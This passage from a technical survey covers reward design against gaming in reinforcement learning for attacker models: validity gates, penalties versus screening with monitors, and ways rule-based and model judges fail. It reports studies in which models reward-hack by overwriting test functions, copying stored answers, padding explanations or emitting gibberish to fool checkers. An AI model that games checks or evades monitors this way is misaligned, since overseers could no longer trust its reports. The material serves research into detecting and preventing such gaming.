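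The paper also claims that a leaking model loses average reward because clean groups earn more than leaking ones, but this needn't be true either. A group with seven clean outputs and a single leak averages 0.95, while the trained models' accuracy scores were between 0.63 and 0.80. The gate probably works simply because the leaking output scores lower than the clean ones in its own group.

A gate on each output stops the model from trading violations for a higher score, and it doesn't need large groups. When the check catches a violation, the judge's score doesn't count, so raising it gains nothing. A large enough penalty would also prevent the trade, but in GRPO it would leave little difference between success and failure, as in the row for −5.

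Zhang and Stadie ran into a version of this with outputs that the software couldn't parse. In an early design, the penalty for these had no upper limit, and negative advantages grew to between 11 and 99 times the size of positive ones. Training began to degenerate at step 35 and stopped at step 63, though the researchers also blame two other faults. They then set the penalty from the advantages $a$ of the valid outputs in the group:

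$$\max\bigl(\min(a)-1,\;-5\max(a)\bigr).$$

An unparseable output thus gets an advantage 1 lower than the worst valid output's, but never further below zero than five times the best valid advantage. In the group with one success, the valid advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, so each invalid output would get −1.58. In the group without a success, all four valid advantages are zero, so the limit is also zero and the invalid outputs get no penalty, unless the batch-wide baseline that Zhang and Stadie also use shifts the values.

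When the models only had instructions to respect the cutoff, 2.1% to 12.7% of their claims were leaks. The complete method reduced this to between 0.6% and 3.7%, so the gate discourages leaks but doesn't eliminate them. A first version of the reward, a weighted sum of leakage and accuracy, had failed badly. Within 50 steps, the model learned to list vague claims with safe dates, and the share of evidence it cited in its reasoning fell from 88% to 53%. By step 200, over 90% of its outputs were unparseable. But that version also left citations out of the reward and penalized malformed outputs too weakly, so its failure isn't clear evidence for the gate.

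### Sums and products

Designers often want to reward more than validity and success, such as an attack's clarity or its faithfulness to the request. The easiest way to combine these scores is a weighted sum. But Zhang and Stadie show that in GRPO, each score's influence on the advantages depends on its weight multiplied by its spread within the group. If the judge's scores vary ten times as much as the validity scores, equal weights give the judge ten times the influence.

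*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), which reports experiments on one or a few GPUs, describes how this can fail in a search agent whose reward was the sum of five terms. Two terms measured how well the final answer matched the reference and whether retrieved text supported the answer. The other three penalized excessive tool calls, repeated searches and malformed calls. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers on separate test questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The agent had learned to search tidily and cite sources without getting the answer right. Verma argues that changing the weights would only have moved the problem, since the agent could earn reward from every term whether or not its answer was correct.

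*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* gives a mathematical account of the same weakness. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) wanted shorter answers without a loss of quality. Let $R$ be the task reward and $S$ a score that rises as the answer gets shorter. If the software adds $\lambda S$ to $R$, the advantage is

$$A=\frac{R-\bar R+\lambda\,(S-\bar S)}{\text{std}(R+\lambda S)},$$

where a bar marks the group's mean. When all the task rewards in a group are equal, $\lambda$ cancels out and the advantage is $(S-\bar S)/\text{std}(S)$. However small the weight, the update from that group pushes towards brevity at full strength.

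This is the same effect that made −0.1 as good as −1 in the group of eight. The effect helps when the added score measures validity, which an attacker needs to learn anyway, but hurts when the score measures something a model can improve while doing its task badly. In experiments by Li and colleagues, answers quickly became shorter and task reward suffered at every weight they tried.

They multiply the two scores instead. The reward's deviation from its group mean then becomes

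$$RS-\overline{RS}=R\,(S-\bar S)+\bar S\,(R-\bar R)-\text{Cov}(R,S).$$

In the first term, the brevity signal is now multiplied by $R$, so a wrong answer with a task reward of zero gains nothing by being short. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the method scored 44.0% using 8,760 tokens (chunks of text) per answer, while ordinary GRPO scored 41.0% using 12,885.

For an attacker, $R$ could be the judge's score and $S$ a rating of how closely the attack follows its task, as in the products that Bullwinkel and colleagues use. Multiplying them closes the shortcut, because a successful attack with a faithfulness of 0.1 earns only a tenth of the full reward. But a faithful attack that fails earns nothing, so when every attack in the group fails, they all score zero and the attacker learns nothing about faithfulness. A sum would still provide that signal, which an inexperienced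 attacker needs most.

### Gates that stay shut

Verma's remedy for the search agent was to let the additional terms count only if the answer was at least partly right. With $f$ as the overlap between the answer and the reference, from 0 to 1, and $\sigma$ as the logistic function, the reward became

$$r=f+f\,\sigma(f)\cdot(\text{the other four terms}).$$

The factor $f\,\sigma(f)$ is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a perfect one. Here correctness gates everything else, whereas a validity check gates the judge's score. Verma reports that the gaming stopped. In a separate test without the gate, the agent completed training but did worse.

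The gate opens gradually because Verma considers a strict 0-or-1 gate unstable. With a strict gate, the reward jumps at the threshold, and an answer that is almost right gets no more reward than one that is far off. Verma also wants the reward to be differentiable, but GRPO doesn't need that because it treats the reward as a plain number. The jump can still add noise. If an attack prompt has to reach a similarity of 0.70 to its request, prompts at 0.69 and 0.71 are practically the same, but the first gets nothing and the second may get the full reward.

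The support for this warning is mostly theoretical. Verma's four completed tests of the reward's structure don't include a 0-or-1 gate, and a later summary in the book labels the successful method "hard" gating. The warning is relevant to thresholds on a graded score, such as the similarity gate that Zhang, Li and colleagues use against off-topic attacks. It doesn't apply to checks for an exact match with a reference answer, because they have no intermediate values to smooth.

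Li and colleagues object to strict gates on correctness for a different reason. Such gates don't carry over to continuous rewards, where no score marks an answer as simply right. Their product is meant to be a continuous version of the gate. They also found that a strict gate doesn't guarantee good results even with right-or-wrong rewards. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, an existing method that penalizes length only when the answer is correct scored 76.0% with a weak penalty and 60.5% with a stronger one, compared with 87.2% for ordinary GRPO.

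A gate on success, whether strict or gradual, is useless if almost nothing succeeds. Verma warns that when $f$ is close to zero on nearly every attempt, the gate blocks all the other terms and the model has nothing to learn from. Validity gates can fail in the same way. If only 2% of an attacker's outputs are valid, 85% of groups of eight contain no valid output at all. Those groups produce no update, whether the reward for invalid outputs is zero or a fixed negative number.

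The usual remedies are to fine-tune the model on good examples first, as Wen and colleagues did when their attacker kept refusing, or to start with easier tasks. A graded reward can also help. TEMPO's gate opened because an output with one leak received a higher reward than an output with three, so the model could learn while the gate was shut. In the hardest case, every group contained a leak at the start of training, but more than half were clean after 25 steps, and 81% were clean at the end, after 211 steps. A designer with several validity checks could similarly give an invalid attack −1 plus a small amount for each check it passes, keeping the total below zero so that a partly valid attack never scores higher than a valid one.

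For agents on long tasks, Verma sorts rewards by when they should count. Rewards and penalties for format, safety and repeated actions always count. Rewards for progress count only if a program confirms that something has changed, for example that a form contains the right values, not just that the agent clicked on it. Rewards for efficiency or style count only after progress or success. In an adversarial game, penalties for invalid attacks would always count, and bonuses for elegance or variety would count only after a successful attack.

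Li and Shi normalize the outcome reward and the rule-based reward separately before combining them, so that neither dominates. Verma found that giving every reward term equal variance made the search agent worse, because correctness then counted no more than avoiding repeated searches. These results don't necessarily conflict, since Li and Shi combine two signals that an agent has to satisfy, while Verma combined five, most of them secondary.

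### Penalizing or dropping flagged outputs

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compares penalties with dropping outputs (screening). The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems where it could cheat by replacing the function that ran the tests. Suspected cheating was flagged by a monitor, which was either a language model or a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The researchers tried a penalty proportional to the monitor's score, a fixed penalty above a threshold, and screening, with ten training runs per setting.

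They also set the penalty's weight at half, one and two times the reward for a correct solution. Low-weight penalties didn't reduce cheating at all, apparently because cheating still earned more on average than honest attempts. Passing the tests earned 3 points, and by the time cheating broke out, honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time, for an average of about 1.05 points. Even if the monitor caught every cheat, a penalty of 1.5 would leave a cheating solution with 1.5 points. In the running example, a penalty below 0.38 is likewise smaller than the advantage of cheating.

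Wong and colleagues do a similar calculation for a simulated monitor that is right 90% of the time and errs at random. With a full-weight penalty, cheating earned an average of 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25, which fits how well that monitor worked.

Stronger penalties suppressed cheating more reliably but caused other problems. With the double-weight proportional penalty, 40% of runs degenerated until the model returned only wrong answers. The monitor's penalty had become such a large part of the reward that avoiding it mattered more than solving the problem.

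Screening had no benefit over penalties when the monitor was a language model. When the monitor was a probe, screening avoided training the model to change its activations in response to the penalty, but some runs still ended in cheating. Wong and colleagues recommend screening when the monitor is a probe, though their probe-based method worked slightly better without it on another task, writing short biographies. These results all come from one small model, and no method stopped the cheating completely without some loss of performance.

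Screening stops flagged outputs from earning reward but gives the model no reason to avoid them. In the running example, the gaming outputs that get past the check still average 0.60, and in the group of eight, dropping the invalid attempts leaves nothing to learn from. When Chen and colleagues left failed attempts out of their generator's training, the share of valid errors fell well below its starting level. A penalty therefore seems better when a program can establish for certain that an attack is invalid.

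Dropping an output makes more sense when a check is inconclusive, for example when an algebra program can't parse "one half". If invalid outputs earn −1, giving inconclusive ones a reward of zero favors them over the invalid ones. In a group with four certainly invalid outputs and four that the program can't parse, the unparseable ones would get an advantage of +1, and the attacker would learn to write answers that the program can't parse.

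## How rule-based checks fail and how they are tested

Every way of combining a check with a judge's score relies on the check usually being right, and a faulty rule repeats the same mistake throughout training. Evidence is mixed on whether rules are more reliable than judges. Judges made errors that simple rules could have stopped in systems that rewrite their own prompts, but a simple rule was far easier to fool than a judge in automated security testing.

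### What went wrong with judges in production

Wahi argues for rules after several months of running automatic prompt optimizers, mostly for contract review. He or she counts eleven kinds of evaluation failure but lists twelve. Four of these are biases in the judge. One judge gave 4 out of 5 to a software library that contained production passwords and silently discarded every error, and it praised the error handling as defensive. Another gave a failing grade to an agent that had correctly flagged an illegal three-year contract term, because it hadn't also flagged a stray semicolon.

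An optimizer can exploit a judge's bias to get a high score. One judge that compared explanations with a reference favoured certain keywords, so the optimizer had the agent begin every explanation with a stock preamble full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects.

Wahi's rules check each proposed change to a prompt before a language model reviews it. They limit the number of edits and added examples, search for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the prompt still parses and keeps its output format. Over about fifty rounds of optimization, Wahi logged 13 rejections or reversals, but these are weaker evidence for the rules than the count suggests. Six of the changes passed both the rules and the model's review, and were caught only when rerunning the evaluation showed that the pass rate had fallen,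 in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Two others broke a limit of one new example per round, although the optimizer's own instructions allowed three. The count also includes a case where a placeholder replaced the scoring rubric, though Wahi says elsewhere that only a human audit caught it. No experiment compares the system with and without its rules.

Four of the twelve failures came from ordinary deterministic code. One was the default rating of 3. In another, a scoring script crashed on correct answers because they arrived as a list, and in a third, a text-overlap threshold failed correct quotations that used an ellipsis. The worst fault was in a script that imported human labels. It marked a clause as compliant whenever a particular string was missing from the record, even if the reviewer had described a violation. The agent's correct warnings about missing tax clauses therefore counted as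 errors, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

### When a rule is easier to fool than a judge

Many security scanners read a system's response to decide whether a test attack on it succeeded. Fujiyama and Shamim (2026), in *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, measured how much of that response an adversary would have to control to make a scanner report a success that never happened. Controlling 2% of the response was enough to fool a typical rule, while the median for eight language-model judges was 50%. The judges were open models with about 7 to 16 billion parameters, so the gap may be different for larger commercial models.

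The rule failed because it relied on text that the adversary could write. Nine of the scanner's fifteen rule-based checks could be fooled, and all nine relied on data that the adversary could write. The other six used evidence outside the adversary's control, such as a secret value created for that test. Fujiyama and Shamim then read the source code of sixteen other checks and predicted which could be fooled. They were right about thirteen. After a wrong prediction led them to assume a more capable adversary, they were right about all sixteen.

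They also built a hardened rule that requires either protected evidence or several agreeing signals. The table shows how often an adversary could forge a success under each method and how many of the scanner's earlier findings the method still confirmed.

| Method | Forged successes | Earlier findings confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 97% | 100% |
| Majority of six judges | 6% | 55% |
| Original rule, with the judges deciding when it doesn't confirm | 99% | 100% |
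| Hardened rule | 0% | 18% |

The hardened rule's 18% is based on 39 findings, while the judges' figures are based on the 31 that every judge assessed. The original rule's 100% is not very informative, because the scanner's own checks selected the findings. Some of those findings might be wrong, so the hardened rule may have lost fewer real ones than it appears from the table.

The combined method does worst because it reports a success if *either* part does, whereas a gate requires *both* parts to accept. The results are therefore stronger evidence against letting a rule grant reward than against letting it veto reward. They are still relevant to gates because an attacker writes all of the text that the gate reads.

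Rule-based checks can fail when the adversary can reach the evidence they rely on. If the scanned system is itself the adversary, it can see the secret values. Fujiyama and Shamim found that none of the public scanner checks they examined remained safe in that case. Reference answers can also be exposed. Some of Wahi's agents could read files left over from earlier evaluations and copied the expected answers word for word. Even a perfect comparison with the reference would have accepted these copies. These agents scored 100% on 47 contract cases, while the same system scored 68.1% without access to the files.

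### Correct answers in other formats

In mathematics, rule-based checkers rarely accept wrong answers, but they reject many correct ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* tested three widely used checkers on 8,000 answers from language models. GPT-4o labelled which answers were correct, and its labels closely matched human judgments on a sample. More than 99% of the answers that the rules accepted were correct, but the rules missed an average of 14% of the correct answers. They missed 22% on the hardest set and more than 40% on general science questions. A rule may fail to match 3 hours with 180 minutes, or an angle of 0.5π with 90°. The rules also missed more of the correct answers from stronger models. In a planted-error game, a rule with this flaw can count a correct answer such as "one half" as an error.

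The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with several checkers. In the mixed designs, a language model rechecked every answer the rules rejected. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, taken at the best point of each run.

| Checker used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 41.0 |
| Rules alone | 55.0 |
| Rules, then a 1.5-billion-parameter model | 57.3 |
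| Rules, then the same model after training as a checker | 55.6 |

Training made the second checker more accurate on a fixed test. It found 62% of the correct answers that the rules had missed, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But after about 450 training iterations, the reward jumped while GPT-4o's assessment of the same model fell. The model had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish. A simple rule could have rejected both, but in this design the rules could only accept answers.

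A different kind of trained checker, which gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, resisted gaming. The reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. The researchers suggest that written reasoning gives an attacker more to influence, since a misleading phrase in the answer can steer the reasoning that leads to the verdict.

Reasoning could improve a judge on honest outputs and still make it easier to manipulate, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Wahi's. Wahi's judge agreed with the reference ratings more often when it wrote its reasons before its score, but Wahi measured agreement on ordinary code, while the mathematics study measured resistance to a model in training.

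### Lists in place of rules

The train puzzles show that a check can accurately test whether a model labels trains correctly without testing whether it found a real rule. Helff and colleagues gave 1,000 of the puzzles to a range of models and counted the answers that labelled the original trains correctly but failed when the trains were renamed. GPT-5 nano, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, gave 368 such answers. On the 250 hardest puzzles, it gave 184 and found a real rule only 3% of the time. The full GPT-5 gave four such answers.

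GPT-5 mini gave more of these answers when it used more computation, with none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high, although it also solved more puzzles properly at the higher settings. Some lists looked like rules, including one that began as a statement about any train but whose condition named particular cars, so it fitted only the trains in the puzzle. A person skimming the answer might miss this, but the renaming test detected it.

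Helff and colleagues attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, since no model trained without it gave a list. This comparison is suggestive at best, because they had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three openly documented Olmo models trained with this method also gave no lists. The third, which had trained for longer, gave 13.

Their training experiment is better evidence, because the two copies of the model differed only in their checker. After about 500 steps, the copy trained with the label checker earned about 3.5 more points (out of 10) than the renaming checker would have given it. For the other copy, this gap stayed close to zero.

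To build such a test, a designer picks a change to the task that shouldn't affect any valid answer. Software then makes the change and rechecks the same answer. In bug injection, for example, deleting every comment shouldn't change how a program behaves. If a planted "bug" disappears along with the comments, the injector's test script was probably checking for a comment.

Renaming can also miss gaming, because it changes the trains' names but not their colours or loads. If every eastbound train has a distinctive combination of features, a model could list those combinations instead of the names. Its answer would pass the renaming check without explaining anything. Checking the answer on new trains or limiting its length would make this harder.

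### Rewarding an incomplete condition

The label checker tests a condition that every good rule meets, but some bad answers meet it too. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured the damage from such conditions on a task where a program can compute the true reward exactly. Their model explains why an access policy allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested, and a good explanation cites exactly the features that determined the decision.

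One faulty checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Every complete and correct explanation meets this condition, but so does a list of all ten features. During 150 steps of training, the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered. By the end, the faulty checker gave an average score of 0.940 on new examples, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Two runs with the exact reward reached an average of 0.871.

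A checker that rewarded the model for covering relevant features but did not penalize irrelevant ones led to the same padding. The remedy is to penalize irrelevant features. Similarly, a gate that checks whether an attack contains an error would accept an answer with twenty careless errors, so a separate condition would be needed to exclude it.

A third checker tested only whether the explanation named the right decision. Nearly every explanation did, so the outputs in each group earned the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

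Incomplete conditions don't always do this much harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared two sets of tests for the same 250 Python problems. The original set has about three tests per problem and accepts some wrong programs. The other has about 105 per problem. Zhang publicly committed to the main analyses, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each set, in five runs of 400 steps.

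Gupta and Joshi cite this study as a case in which inflated reward did no harm. On new problems, the models trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.2 points higher, and the data rule out an advantage of more than about 0.75 points at the 95% level. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones, and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. The weak tests had therefore rewarded incorrect programs, but failing the stronger tests didn't prove that a program had a bug.

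The wrong programs may differ from the padded explanations in how widely one trick works. Citing every feature earns reward on every request. The wrong programs looked like honest attempts at particular problems, and in the largest group all 55 were different. The untrained model already made the same errors. The model therefore had no general trick to learn, at least at this size and over this many steps. An attacker that can earn reward everywhere with one stock phrase does have a general trick, as did the model that padded its explanations.

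### Rules for fixed fields and a judge for text

Many tasks have some parts that a rule can check and others that need a judge. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a simulated phone with email, a calendar, a taxi service and other apps. Its checker compares every action that changes something, such as sending a message, with a stored list of required actions. Actions that only look things up aren't checked, so an agent can explore freely.

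A program checks that the agent used the right tools the right number of times, in a valid order and, where it matters, on time. It also requires an exact match for fixed fields such as ID numbers. A language model assesses only flexible fields, such as the wording of an email, using a written rubric and additional checks against gaming. Even if an agent words an email to get a high score from the model, it still fails the program's check if it sends the email to the wrong person.

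On 450 human-labelled runs, this mixed checker agreed with the labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a language model that judged the whole run. Of the runs it accepted, 99% were real successes, compared with 53% for the language model. It also missed fewer real successes, so the rules didn't improve its accuracy simply by making it stricter. These results come from a fixed set of runs, however, and the trained mathematics checker also looked better on a fixed set before a model learned to game it.

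### Planting known faults

A check that never rejects anything may be broken or may have had nothing to catch, and a log can't show which. For example, none of Wahi's safeguards intervened during the largest optimization run, which used 100 cases. A tester can find out whether checks work by writing outputs with known faults, running them through the checks and counting how many get through. Where possible, each output should have only one fault, so that one working check doesn't hide the failure of another.

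In the capital-of-France game, a tester might submit "Paris", "PARIS", "Paris." and "the City of Light", all of which the gate should reject. The test set also needs unusual but valid attacks, such as "Lyon, not Paris", because otherwise a gate that rejects everything would pass by catching every planted fault.

Even if the checks catch all 30 planted faults, the true miss rate for faults of that kind could be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. With 300 faults, the limit falls to about 1%. Neither test covers kinds of fault that the tester didn't think of. For example, Wahi's search for instructions to use tools looks for known phrases, so it misses the same instruction in other words.

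*From Accuracy to Robustness* describes a test of this kind for language-model checkers. The researchers took 471 mathematics problems and replaced the answers with 13 types of worthless output, including stray symbols, gibberish and confident claims to be correct. The table shows how often three checkers accepted some of these outputs.

| Checker | Stray symbols | Gibberish | Misleading opening phrases |
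|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-billion-parameter model, untrained | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.7% |
| The same model after training as a checker | 29.5% | 10.6% | 35.0% |
| 3-billion-parameter checker that gives a direct verdict | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The untrained model was nearly as easy to fool as the trained one, yet no model exploited it during training. The researchers suspect that their Qwen model was too weak to find the loopholes. A related explanation, based on Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure, is that a loophole matters only if the model produces the output that opens it. A high acceptance rate for planted faults is therefore a warning that a stronger attacker might exploit loopholes that a weaker one never found.

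Before training, Zhang audited the weak tests by sampling 16 programs per problem from the model and flagging those that passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones. The model later received more undeserved reward on problems with more flagged programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. This kind of audit finds natural mistakes that a tester might not imagine. Sixteen samples would probably miss rare outputs, which planted faults can cover. The audit also needs a better checker, but only for a small batch of outputs.

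### Measuring which output a checker prefers

Methods like GRPO depend on which outputs score higher than others. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore write pairs of explanations whose true scores are known and different. They measure how often the checker scores the worse one higher, counting a tie as half, and call this the *selection error*. It was 0.504 for the checker that tested only the decision, no better than chance, and 0.208 for the one that accepted padded explanations.

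They also record whether the checker overrates outputs on average or underrates them. Let $s$ be the selection error and $u$ the share of training steps in which outputs in the same group earn different rewards. In their main experiments, the loss in true score compared with exact rewards was roughly

$$\text{loss} \approx \beta\,s\,u,$$

where $\beta$ was 1.81 for checkers that overrated outputs and 0.77 for those that underrated them. With $s=0.2$ and $u=0.6$, the expected losses are 0.22 and 0.09. A checker that is too generous rewards a bad habit that the model can learn, while one that is too harsh mostly wastes good outputs.

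The exact numbers don't carry over to other setups. When the researchers repeated the experiments with different training software, $\beta$ was only 0.57 and 0.18, which would make the losses 0.07 and 0.02. Generous checkers still did more harm, but the estimates are too uncertain to say how much more. All the models had at most about 4 billion parameters and did the same kind of task.

The audit also cleared a language-model judge that the researchers had expected to be gamed. The judge's selection error was 0.090, and it slightly underrated outputs on the training tasks. A model trained with it reached a true score of 0.865, about the same as with exact rewards. This result comes from a single run of 150 steps, which may be too few for a model to find a rare loophole.

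For an adversarial game, each pair could contain a real attack and an output that should get no reward, such as a correct answer or a refusal. A checker that often scores the second output higher needs fixing before training starts.

### Audits that never affect the reward

Tests before training can't cover outputs that the attacker invents later, so auditors need checks that run during training but never affect the reward, like the hidden anchor that exposed the self-judging mathematics models. In the experiments with mathematics checkers, GPT-4o provided such a check by grading answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. The gap between its grades and the reward revealed the gaming.

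Wahi sets some cases aside at the start and never shows them to the optimizer. After each round, the system reports only the pass rate on these cases, to avoid revealing details that could help the optimizer adapt. In the run with 100 cases, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for optimization and by 10.5 points on the 19 set aside, which suggests a real improvement. Most of the other sets held back only four to eight cases, so a single case changes the pass rate by 12 to 25 points and this check can detect only a large failure.

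An audit that takes less work is to include a task that no agent can pass honestly. Wahi calls this a canary and discovered its value by accident. To pass one contract case, an agent had to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Honest runs failed the case, but the agents that had copied the stored answers passed it, which revealed the copying. Wahi now includes such cases deliberately and treats a perfect score as a reason to investigate.

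A bug-injection game could have a similar canary. If the injector may edit only a file that no test uses, it shouldn't be able to make any test fail. A reported success would mean the injector had tampered with the tests or one of them fails at random. But canaries can miss selective cheating, because a model that recognises one could choose not to cheat on it.

An audit also loses its value if designers keep adjusting the system until it passes. Wahi tuned a judge on 15 code directories until its scores exactly matched the reference scores 80% of the time. On the full set of 54, they matched only 51.9% of the time.

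### Hardening a checker in rounds

Testing usually reveals faults, and fixing one can create another, so designers repeat the process. They search for an output that gets undeserved reward, change the checker, and rerun all earlier tests, including those with valid outputs. Zhang describes recent work by Zhong and colleagues that automates this for agent benchmarks. One side looks for exploits, and the other repairs the checker until the known exploits stop working. That goal is limited because blocking one exploit can make another possible, as Lyu and colleagues found.

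Wahi reports six rounds of trying to improve a code judge. In the first round, the judge used its original instructions and agreed exactly with the reference scores 46.3% of the time. Over the next four rounds, Wahi tightened the definitions, limited the scores for known types of defect and asked the judge to verify its reasoning, and exact agreement fell to 42.6%. In the last round, Wahi did not change the scoring criteria but required the judge to give its reasons before its score, and agreement rose to 51.9%.

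Wahi concludes that restricting what a judge can do works better than asking it to behave differently. The evidence is thin, because the improvement over the original instructions amounts to three of the 54 directories. The reference scores for 39 of the 54 also came from another model, so the judge may partly have learned to match that model's scoring.

Rewriting a flawed check does not always fix it. Fujiyama and Shamim compared six versions of a rule for detecting sensitive data in a response, and an adversary could fool all six. The two that ignored misleading sentences raised false alarms on 79% and 66% of unaltered responses, because harmless identifiers can look like passwords. They conclude that the problem is the task itself, which requires a decision based on text that the adversary can write.

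They got better results by adding a third verdict. When the hardened rule can't confirm a finding, the system refers it to a person instead of rejecting it. In their tests, the system confirmed no forged success automatically and lost no earlier finding. It referred 97% of the manipulated responses, but none of the unaltered responses that contained no finding. Adversarial training produces far too many outputs for people to review each doubtful one. The training software can instead drop the doubtful outputs from the update and save a sample for people to read, so that the next version of the rule can handle such cases.

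## General principles for rewards that resist gaming

Testing can find loopholes in a particular check, but it doesn't show which kinds of rewards can be gamed. In a mathematical analysis, Skalse and colleagues found that almost any reward that differs from what the designer wants can be gamed in principle, so safety has to come from limiting what the model can do or how strongly training optimizes it for the reward.

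### When a proxy is hackable

A *policy* is a model's complete behaviour, meaning the probability it gives to each possible output for each prompt. Let $J^*(\pi)$ be the average true reward of policy $\pi$, and $\tilde J(\pi)$ its average under the *proxy*, the reward that training actually uses. The proxy is *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

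$$\tilde J(\pi') > \tilde J(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J^*(\pi') < J^*(\pi).$$

Under this definition, some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The definition covers every pair of policies in the set, even if training would never move from one to the other.

The capital of France game gives a small example. Suppose there are three policies, each of which gives the same answer every time, and the designer values a convincing wrong answer at 1, a useless wrong answer at 0.2 and the truth at 0. These values are invented.

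| Policy | True reward | Judge alone | Judge with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "Lyon" | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Always "banana" | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Always "Paris" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The judge's score alone is hackable, because switching from "Lyon" to "Paris" raises it from 0.6 to 1 while the true reward falls from 1 to 0. With the gate, no switch among these three policies raises the score while lowering the true reward. "Banana" and "Paris" now earn the same score, but the definition allows ties.

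A real model can also mix its answers. Suppose one policy says "Lyon" 45% of the time and "banana" otherwise. It earns a gated reward of 0.27 and a true reward of 0.56. Another policy says "Lyon" and "Paris" half the time each, and earns a gated reward of 0.30 and a true reward of 0.50. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the gated reward and lowers the true reward, so the gated reward is still hackable. To prevent this, the gated reward would have to give "banana" exactly 0.12, a fifth of what "Lyon" earns, which is the same ratio as in the designer's true reward.

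Stochastic policies can choose their outputs at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The average reward is a sum weighted by how often the policy takes each action, so small changes in those frequencies expose any difference in the relative values the two rewards assign. Restricting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because it still leaves room for small changes.

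The result for finite sets of policies is more encouraging. If at least two of the policies behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a perfect copy of the true ranking. The gated reward on the three fixed answers is an example of such a proxy.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. A reward counts as hackable if gaming is possible, even if it never happens. In the example, the harmful move lowers the true reward by only 0.06, and an attacker that keeps raising the gated reward ends up always saying "Lyon", which scores best on both rewards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a narrower guarantee that covers only a reference policy and the best policy under a repaired proxy. If the best policy scores higher than the reference policy on the proxy, it can't score lower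 on the true reward. The guarantee doesn't cover the intermediate policies that training produces.

### Guards and shaping

An invariant lowers the proxy reward for policies that violate it. If a policy's outputs always pass the check, its gated reward equals the judge's score, so the invariant does not prevent gaming by that policy, such as answering "the City of Light" to get past a text comparison. A rule that rejects valid attacks also creates new ways to game the reward, because the attacker can gain by replacing a good attack that the rule rejects with a worse one that it accepts.

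Designers sometimes add rewards for another purpose, to speed up learning by giving credit for intermediate steps. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to do this without changing which policy is best. Their method, *potential-based shaping*, assigns each state $s$, or situation the model can be in, a number $\Phi(s)$ called its potential. Each move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an additional

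$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount applied to later rewards. Over a whole attempt, the model gains each state's potential on arrival and loses it on leaving, so almost everything cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other form of added reward preserves the best policy in every environment.

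Suppose a bug injector's potential rises from 0 to 0.3 once its edited program runs. Ignoring the discount, the injector gains 0.3 in reward at that point and loses it when the attempt ends, so it gets early feedback but no net reward from the potential. With an ordinary bonus of 0.3, it could earn reward for edits that run but break nothing.

Potential-based shaping can make a correct reward easier to learn from without changing which policy is best. A guard is useful when the reward is wrong, so it must change which policy is best under that proxy. In the capital of France game, the best policy under the judge's score is to answer "Paris", and shaping would leave it best. If the whole answer counts as one step, the shaping term is the same for every answer to the prompt, so GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean. A guard that rejects only invalid outputs changes the best policy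 without lowering the reward for any valid attack.

### Reward only what can be checked

A reward based on a reliable check is less likely to reinforce work that doesn't deserve it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a language model supplies the reward), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. When the reward came from a program that compared final answers with stored ones, accuracy on new problems peaked at 77.3%. When it came from a weaker Gemini model that judged the solutions without seeing the stored answers, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell.

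Even a reward that a program can check completely may encourage the wrong behavior. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) used one rule to reward correct answers and another to reward the required format. A small model focused too much on the format, which was easier, and its accuracy suffered. In another experiment, a model's accuracy on the hardest group of problems rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 training steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest group held up. Ackermann and colleagues describe this as a form of gaming. But the drop is less than one percentage point, and the model still had to answer correctly to earn the reward, so it could be ordinary overtraining.

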